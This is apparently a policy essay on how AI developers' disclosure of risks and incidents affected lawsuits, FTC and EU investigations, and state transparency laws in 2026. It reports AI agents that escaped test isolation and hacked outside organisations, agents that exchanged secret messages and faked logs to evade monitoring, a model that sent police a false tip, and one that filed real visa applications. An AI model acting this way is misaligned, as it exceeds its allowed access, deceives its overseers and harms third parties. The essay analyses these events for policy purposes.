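- Anthropic: Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly"
- SpaceX: Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon"
- Google: a paper from its DeepMind lab on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity"
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg's acknowledgment that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns".

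The plaintiffs also quote the warning about insurance in a version of Anthropic's prospectus that the company filed two days before they sued.

The warnings help the plaintiffs by suggesting that the companies knew of the danger and by making an extreme-sounding claim about human extinction easier for a judge to take seriously. But the suit doesn't depend on them alone. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the nonprofits' allegation that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. The incidents support that allegation regardless of what the executives have said.

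Less outspoken companies were sued too. Zuckerberg's words are the mildest on the list, yet the plaintiffs want the same order against Meta as against Anthropic. They are seeking an injunction, not damages, so the company with the most alarming quotations wouldn't pay more if they won. Amazon and Microsoft also train AI models and weren't sued, but that may have more to do with how advanced their models are than with what their executives have said.

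A plaintiff can also use one company's warning against another. If Amodei says AI could go very badly, that is evidence about the technology Google builds, too. Google would have gained little in this case by saying nothing as long as Anthropic kept issuing warnings. The warnings may have raised legal risk for the whole industry, but that isn't a disclosure penalty for the company that gave them, because it would have faced much the same suit if it had stayed silent.

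Public warnings and disclosure don't always go together. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade, but his company, xAI, scored lowest of the five developers on transparency. The complaint's introduction quotes interviews, blog posts, a research paper and a securities filing, but none of its quotations about catastrophe comes from a model card. A developer could publish detailed test results without giving plaintiffs any statements about catastrophe to quote.

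Companies can also be sued for making reassuring statements. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. None of these allegations depends on OpenAI having been too frank about its risks.

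### What developers gain from disclosure

Sacks's accusation assumes that warnings about AI benefit the company that issues them. Others suspect that the warnings are marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* refers to Anthropic's "marketing of Fable's cybersecurity capabilities", though it argues that the June order was about more than that.

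In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, Public Citizen attacks AI companies for jointly warning of cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Public Citizen is also one of the four plaintiffs relying on such warnings in court. These positions are compatible because a company can be right about a danger and still lobby against rules to reduce it.

The theory that developers disclose risks to market their products fits some disclosures much better than others. The claim that Mythos can find flaws that human experts missed for decades is both a warning and an advertisement, but the claim that Claude blackmails engineers does little to promote the product, except perhaps by making the company look honest. Anthropic has published both kinds of claim, though if developers disclosed only to sell products, we would expect many of the first kind and very few of the second.

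Commercial results are at least consistent with the theory. By June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic had closed a $65 billion funding round at a $965 billion valuation, so its candor clearly had not ruined it. But investors may have been drawn by its models' capability instead. OpenAI had a lower transparency score than Anthropic and far more users, while IBM's near-perfect score did little for its competitive position in AI. Customers may value openness, but most clearly choose a model for other reasons.

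Openness could also bring influence over policy. Anthropic says it worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up voluntary vetting of new models. Ten days after the order, the government restricted Anthropic's two best models. At the G7 summit the following week, Altman sat next to Trump while Amodei sat on the other side of the table. Anthropic's access gave it little protection, and if its warnings were meant to win favorable federal treatment, they didn't work.

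Giving outsiders access also helps a developer find its own mistakes. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. When British and American government testers were given access to unreleased safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, they found universal jailbreaks (techniques that unlock a wide range of harmful behavior), and the companies used the results to improve their defenses. This seems to me the most convincing benefit, but the testers had confidential access, so a developer can get most of it without publishing anything.

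### What developers withhold about internal use

Model cards mostly describe models available to the public. Developers also use models internally, sometimes before release, to write code, run experiments and help train the next generation. They have volunteered a few facts about this internal use. OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Anthropic has said that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development, and that those using it reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

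*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists what outsiders would need to know to judge the risk, and which no standard currently obliges developers to make public. The list includes:

- how much of a company's computing power goes to internal models
- whether those models work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days
- what share of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews
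- whether anyone has tested if the models can fool the systems that monitor them.

Developers have said little about why they withhold this information, so the paper infers the likely reasons. One is the danger, mentioned earlier, of helping rivals and attackers. Another is that news of a big shift toward internal use could push rivals to speed up. A company that admitted to giving its models a lot of freedom could also attract attention from the public or regulators.

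A company may keep information secret because of competition or security, even if it has nothing to be ashamed of, or because it fears being punished for bad news. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because a company worried about embarrassment can always cite competition or security, much as OpenAI did when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4.

The paper suggests that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. This would address most concerns about rivals and attackers, but the paper concedes that a regulator might still object to what it reads in the confidential version. A developer that lets its models change training code for days without human review would therefore still have a reason not to disclose it.

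## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who disclosed and what followed

Outsiders learned a lot about developers' internal tests in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies broke into other organizations' computer systems. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves, and the testers hadn't meant them to attack real targets. Some developers announced break-ins within days of finding them, but Google confirmed break-ins by its models only after a newspaper had learned of them.

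Investigations and lawsuits followed, but disclosure did not necessarily cause them. Investigators and plaintiffs may have pursued a developer because of the incident itself, because it reported the incident late, or because it was so well known that any inquiry into AI would start with it.

### Four developers and one testing firm

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, runs exercises in which a model tries to hack into a fictional organization. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during these exercises. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company and that someone had left internet access on by mistake.

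Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in similar breaches in Irregular's tests, and the firm confirmed that Gemini's case had the same security issues. Irregular said it had notified the relevant labs in late July. So four developers had much the same accident for much the same reason, and all of them apparently knew by August. Their situations are more closely matched than in the blackmail scenario Anthropic ran on 16 models, because here each developer had its own incident to report.

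| Developer | When it knew | How the public learned, and what the developer published | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late July, from a review of its own records | Anthropic's post of July 30, then a longer report | FTC demands for documents and testimony; a reported EU investigation |
| OpenAI | By late July, according to Irregular | OpenAI's disclosure of additional incidents over the summer, after it had admitted to the Hugging Face breach | An FTC demand for documents; a reported EU investigation; lawsuits, mostly over other matters |
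| Meta | By late July, according to Irregular | Apparently Meta's own disclosure, before mid-September | No announced action against Meta alone |
| Google | By late July, according to Irregular | A Wall Street Journal report, which Google confirmed on September 18 in a short statement | Criticism of its delay; no announced FTC demand |

The entry for Meta is the least certain. Sabin describes Google as one of the only labs that hadn't yet disclosed such a breach, which implies that Meta had. All four developers are defendants in the suit that nonprofits filed in November, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

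Anthropic probably had the best chance of keeping its incidents quiet. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that Anthropic found the three incidents only by reviewing about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's first disclosure. Neither Anthropic nor the three organizations had noticed anything at the time. A casual check could easily have missed incidents that occurred about once in every 47,000 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained what had happened and what the company would change, and urged other labs to carry out similar reviews.

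Google's confirmation came 50 days later. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on its testing procedures. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that Google told the public only when the newspaper asked for a comment. Its silence seems to have delayed the story by seven weeks and made it slightly worse. Google probably couldn't have delayed it much longer, because Irregular and the three affected companies also knew.

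Anthropic's incidents involved production data, publicly uploaded malware and a compromised company network, whereas Gemini reportedly stopped after identifying the companies as real. That difference could justify treating Anthropic more harshly. But Google published much less about its incidents, which may look milder partly for that reason.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had a more serious incident outside Irregular's tests. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems but couldn't say who, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had broken in while it was testing their hacking ability with weaker safeguards than usual. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

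These models had broken out of an isolated environment, whereas Gemini had used a connection that someone left open. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the breach affected more outside organizations than the company first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

OpenAI's admission prompted fresh calls for curbs on the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach and let a third party investigate it.

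On September 29, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice" that threatened serious harm to the public (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Business-practice law is an understandable choice. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorized access, and that it's hard to identify a responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. So OpenAI, unlike a human hacker, could admit to the break-in without confessing to a crime.

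Without that admission, the law group would at first have had nobody to sue. But the suit is a disclosure penalty only to the extent that OpenAI could have stayed anonymous. Let L be the cost to OpenAI once people know it was responsible, s the extra cost of having hidden it, and p the chance that someone else traces the attack. Disclosing costs L and staying silent costs p(L + s) on average, so the disclosure penalty is

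L − p(L + s).

With L at $10 million and s at $5 million, the penalty for disclosing is $2.5 million if the chance of being traced is 50%. The penalty disappears at 67%, and at 80% OpenAI saves $2 million by coming forward. A high chance seems realistic because the victim had already gone public and was looking for the attacker. Most of OpenAI's costs from the Hugging Face breach therefore probably came from the breach itself rather than from disclosing it.

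Anthropic's situation was different because its victims didn't know they had been hacked. If the chance of exposure had been only 30%, silence would have cost $4.5 million on average in the same example, and the penalty for disclosing would have been $5.5 million. That 30% seems too low because Irregular knew about the problem, but Anthropic still gave up more by disclosing than OpenAI did.

### Florida's injunction request

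Florida sued OpenAI in June, before any of these disclosures, over its claims about ChatGPT's safety. On September 28 the state asked the court for a temporary injunction, alleging that OpenAI's safety measures were inadequate. Walker reports that the request cited an Axios article from two days earlier. According to Axios, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of which the public hadn't heard about.

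Florida was therefore relying on reporters' work about partly undisclosed incidents as well as on a company's own announcement. If OpenAI had published more, the state could have quoted OpenAI instead of Axios, so more openness might not have helped in court. But it would have made it harder to suggest that the company was hiding something. On the other hand, OpenAI's July admission may have prompted reporters to investigate.

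The alarming-sounding "tens of thousands" were potential incidents under investigation, and a developer that never searched its logs would have had none to investigate.

The article also covered Anthropic, but Florida's request concerned only OpenAI. The simplest explanation is that Florida already had a case against OpenAI and that ChatGPT is the better-known consumer product, neither of which depends on which company disclosed more.

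### When the FTC investigation began

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The confirmation came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission and two months after Anthropic's, so the investigation looked like a response to those admissions.

But the investigation seems to have come first. Walker writes that it had been under way "for weeks" and predated OpenAI's disclosure of July 21. Both can be true only if "weeks" means at least ten. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that it had been under way for months. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also says that the agency opened it before OpenAI's unreleased model went rogue. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas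 to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says it began in the summer.

These accounts are consistent if the investigation began between June and mid-July. The summer's disclosures can't have prompted the investigation unless the officials who gave the accounts misremembered when it began or had a reason to backdate it.

The disclosures may well have changed the direction of the FTC's investigation. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before any lawsuit. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The investigation began before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't originally have been about that breach. OpenAI's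 and Anthropic's posts also showed investigators which records to ask for, and a company that has described an incident in public can't easily claim to have no records of it.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic?

Curi's later article, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), says that OpenAI was the only company besides Anthropic to receive an FTC demand in October. If the FTC had been choosing its targets by who disclosed, Meta should have received one too. Google didn't receive one either, but its silence can't be the whole reason, because its incidents had been public for 26 days by then.

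So among the four developers, disclosure doesn't distinguish those the FTC pursued from those it left alone. Prominence distinguishes them somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, and they had dominated the year's arguments about it. They had also reported more incidents than Google, which might reflect worse conduct, a more thorough search for incidents, or both.

Four companies are very few to draw conclusions from, and the list of recipients isn't final, since the FTC said it would send more demands later. Its investigation also covers METR, an evaluation group that doesn't sell AI models. Including METR is hard to explain as a penalty for incidents, and it could make outside evaluators more cautious about what they publish.

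The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious, for a different reason. Walker reports that he thinks AI companies are trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors. He is objecting to warnings and lobbying, much as David Sacks did in 2025, and not to incident reports. His objection also applies to several developers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed the idea of a slowdown when Dario Amodei called for one in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

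On October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi took this as apparent confirmation of Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. But the agency's spokesperson said, without naming them, that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic demonstrably got worse publicity on the day it was pitching to investors. Whether it also got a tougher investigation will be clearer once the other recipients are known.

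### How deception law treats safety claims

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

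If a developer's website says that it tests dangerous abilities only in sealed environments, and one of those environments turns out to have a working internet connection, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. The developer's truthful report on the incident wouldn't itself be deceptive, but it would be good evidence that the website's statement was false. The FTC can compare the two by asking for marketing materials along with incident records.

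A developer that never described its testing has given the FTC fewer statements to compare with its conduct. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC found that International Harvester's failure to warn customers was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had said nothing misleading about the danger. The Supreme Court similarly distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in Macquarie. Silence is therefore a partial defense, but it doesn't protect a company whose conduct is harmful enough to be unfair.

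As with SolarWinds' security statement, the risk comes mainly from reassuring claims. A developer that published its incidents in detail and made no general claims about how seriously it takes safety would be harder to accuse of deception than a rival that did the opposite.

In a case over the summer's incidents, the FTC would also need to show that the safety claims mattered to consumers. That would be a weak point, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its developer isolates its tests. Claims about protecting children or private data would be easier to use. The agency also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this law. It usually seeks an order governing future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

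### Who got requests from the EU's AI Office?

The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic looks like the best example of openness backfiring. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026), citing that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

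Yet the AI Office had been sending such requests to many companies. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent the first ones on August 24, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. They went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models the law treats as posing systemic risks. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and confirmed that Chinese companies were among them.

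Accounts differ on how many companies the European Commission questioned about safety and security. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the number at more than 30. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that the security questions went to a smaller group of advanced developers, and that the 30 or more requests were a separate set about copyright. It adds that the Commission did not send security requests to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

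That last point may explain how both stories can be true. OpenAI and Anthropic could have been among the providers that the AI Office skipped in August because they were already cooperating, and then received formal requests when it found their documents inadequate. In that case, their openness delayed the requests by a few weeks but then left them in the same position as everyone else. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so this is a guess, and both companies may instead have received the August requests with the rest. In either case, the AI Office didn't spare developers that had volunteered nothing.

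The focus on the hacking incidents is more specific to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have gained from waiting, since its incidents became public two months after OpenAI's breach and Euronews named only the other two companies. But Hugging Face had itself announced the breach, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it from European regulators by staying silent.

According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares mentions no sanction for this as of late September. Company lawyers would certainly notice that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI did report, led to an investigation. But that breach was probably more serious, so it's risky to read much into the difference.

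The investigation may come to little because lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act, which is built around products placed on the market, applies to models still in testing. Virkkunen maintains that it covers a model's whole life. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss models escaping control, which suggests that officials see such escapes as a problem with the technology and not just with two companies.

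### Late reports to Australia and Philadelphia

Some of the sharpest criticism was about timing. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

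Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October, when it published a report on unintended actions by its models. One model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the police criticized a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it.

| Incident | From incident to discovery | From discovery to notice |
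|---|---|---|
| Gemini's break-ins | About two months | About seven weeks, to the public |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear | About a month, to the government |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | About two months | A week or two, to the police |

Anthropic disclosed the incident fairly quickly after discovering it. Most of the delay came from not noticing what its model had done, so better monitoring would have shortened it by months, while faster disclosure would have saved only days. Because a developer can't withhold what it hasn't discovered, this was a failure of monitoring rather than candor. It was still a failing, since a false tip can waste detectives' time or lead them to an innocent person.

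OpenAI made a public statement about the Hugging Face breach within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. It then had to correct the number of organizations affected, but Hugging Face praised its account. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited until it knew more, and the delay led to an apology. The two cases suggest that victims mind an early mistake less than a late notice, although a government agency may be harder to please than a technology company.

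That is more encouraging than the Mimecast settlement, where the SEC charged the company over details missing from its announcement. Investors rely on a company's figures when they trade, but a hacked organization mostly needs to know quickly that it should check its systems.

The companies penalized for disclosing late were those that had eventually come forward or confirmed the story, because a report that is never made can't be criticized as late. They could have avoided most of this criticism by reporting sooner, so it gives developers a reason to disclose quickly and only a weak reason not to disclose at all.

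### The visa applications

Anthropic's October report also described a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy didn't load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. Hoefer writes that none were processed, that the department said its systems were never compromised, and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

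The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent," according to Curi, and announced that every developer must immediately report and remedy such incidents. Ferguson co-chairs the task force, and the FTC sent out its demands five days after Curi's outlet covered the task force's response.

The FTC would almost certainly have sent Anthropic some demand for information even without the report. Capelouto and Gold had written on September 30 that the agency was expected to demand information within weeks, and OpenAI received a demand as well. The FTC may, however, have added the questions about the visa applications at the last minute.

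Anthropic could probably have avoided the rebuke by staying silent, since twenty incomplete applications that nobody processed could easily have gone unnoticed. Of all the consequences of the 2026 incidents, the rebuke comes closest to a pure penalty for disclosure. Anthropic found the problem, reported it without being asked and was publicly accused. Any rival whose models had done something similar faced no such accusation if it hadn't looked for the problem or hadn't reported it.

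So far the penalty appears small. The new reporting duty applies to Anthropic's competitors too, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale the following month. A larger penalty may come later. Hoefer warns that a candid report can help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Anthropic's report gives dates and describes failures, and the FTC has asked the company for its records on such incidents.

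## Mandatory AI transparency rules and protection for developers that report

Developers disclosed most of the 2026 break-ins without any American law clearly requiring it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general US rule requires a developer to reveal dangerous behavior by a model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. But California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed AI transparency laws. In principle, these laws reduce the advantage of silence by making quiet companies disclose too. But they leave much to the developer's judgment, so a developer that interprets its duties broadly can still end up worse off than one that interprets them narrowly.

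### Who must disclose what

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act is broader, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply with it. Most of the table comes from a comparison by METR, and the information on Illinois's fines comes from Latham & Watkins.

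| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵, with exceptions |
| Annual revenue, for most duties | Over $500 million | Same | Same | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
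| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

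SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A model card containing this information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. They must also report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

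Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That wording makes it harder to delay a report by investigating slowly, as OpenAI did with the Australian government. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which checks whether the developer followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe.

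In Europe, the code of practice asks for more detail about each incident, including its root cause. A developer that has signed the code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta hasn't, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Why California didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach

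SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

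At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was clearly right on the first three grounds. Nobody was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth ground is a closer call because OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. They did so during a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking ability, and it's debatable whether such a test is "designed to elicit" deception of the tester. Officials could still have decided that the behavior didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A spokesperson for the office said only that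 the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The gap was partly deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. That removes most near misses. The law's whistleblower section is slightly wider because it also covers the theft of model weights that damages property. The law could therefore protect an employee who tells the attorney general about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

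State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could compromise another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal is sensible. It would also benefit OpenAI, which has already had to reveal its own incidents and presumably wants its rivals to look for theirs.

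### The dispute over the EU's definition

OpenAI notified the EU about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one in future cases.

The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to harm such as a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. If a model breaks into a company's systems but does little damage, the incident may not qualify. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them, but developers can decline to sign it.

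It is also unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, so it was probably an easier case than a breach involving only an unreleased model.

An unclear duty to report can penalize candor much as a voluntary regime does. If two developers have the same borderline incident, the more cautious one will report it and face questions, while the other will conclude that it had no duty to report. The second developer avoids those questions if it is right, and even if it is wrong, the AI Office has to discover the incident before it can act.

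### How a detailed safety framework creates more liability

SB 53's rules on safety frameworks can also penalize candor. A developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but it decides how much to promise. If it fails to follow its own framework, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose two developers each skip one in 20 of their planned safety steps, through haste or oversight. The first developer's framework commits it to 40 specific steps, so it can expect to break two promises on average, for a maximum of $2 million in fines. The second plans the same 40 steps but commits itself to only four of them and otherwise promises "appropriate testing". It can expect to break 0.2 promises on average, for a maximum of $200,000. The more forthcoming developer faces ten times the liability for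 the same conduct.

The real difference is probably larger, because outsiders can check a specific promise against a model card much more easily than they can prove that testing wasn't "appropriate".

SB 53 protects a developer that in good faith makes a false statement about its compliance, if the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework can use it against a charge of misleading the public but not against a charge of violating the framework.

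One good reason to make frameworks binding is that, before SB 53, a developer could win praise for a strict framework and then quietly ignore it. The law lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that finds a promise impractical can weaken it openly. That is better than breaking the promise in secret, but having to weaken it publicly still gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend making fewer promises in the first place.

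New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does, which should make it harder for developers to be vague. Illinois's audits could instead encourage vagueness. Auditors must describe material deviations from the law's framework requirements, and developers must publish a redacted copy of the report. A framework with 40 specific commitments gives an auditor more possible deviations to find than a vague one does.

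### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned this kind of promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

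*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the extra safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that the model had shown no such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

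The Midas Project still argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also argued that the company couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also rejected OpenAI's reading and said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

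It's hard to say who was right about the wording. If a framework says that safeguards apply at a certain risk level, a reader will reasonably expect them at that level. But OpenAI wrote the document when breaking it had no legal consequences, so "ambiguous" may also be a fair description.

OpenAI's caution made the allegation possible. In its system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold but was treating it as if it had. A developer that waited for definitive evidence would have given the model a lower rating, and nobody could have accused it of omitting the safeguards that go with a "high" rating. Most of the evidence in the dispute came from documents that OpenAI had published.

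So far the allegation seems to have had little effect on OpenAI beyond some bad press. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and has announced no action over that release.

Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar argument after the Hugging Face breach. They told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached "critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, at which development has to stop until stronger safeguards are in place. The following month, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level and that it had paused some internal work on the model. Announcing this fit the framework better than silence would have, but critics also learned from the announcement exactly which safeguards to ask about.

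### Would SB 53's fine make a developer report?

Suppose a developer has an incident that SB 53 clearly covers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that California will find out if it says nothing. By the self-reporting condition given earlier, it does better to report if

r + h ≤ p × f.

The maximum fine f is $1 million, so the right-hand side is $50,000. California doesn't charge for a report made on time, so r is zero. Reporting therefore pays only if h, which covers all its other costs, is $50,000 or less. A few days of work by outside lawyers could cost more than that.

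If h is $2 million, no chance of detection can satisfy this condition, since even a developer certain to be caught would pay only $1 million. If discovery brings the same lawsuits and bad press as reporting, the expected cost of silence rises to 5% of $3 million, or $150,000, which is still far less than $2 million.

The table shows the most a developer would pay to avoid a 5% chance of each maximum fine. The EU figure assumes a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

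| Law | Maximum fine | 5% of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| SB 53 before late amendments | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $150,000 |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $30 million |

The EU's law gives large developers a serious financial reason to report incidents that it clearly covers, and California's does not. A prosecutor might find several violations in one concealed incident, such as a missing report, a misleading statement and a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Three maximum fines would raise the $50,000 to $150,000.

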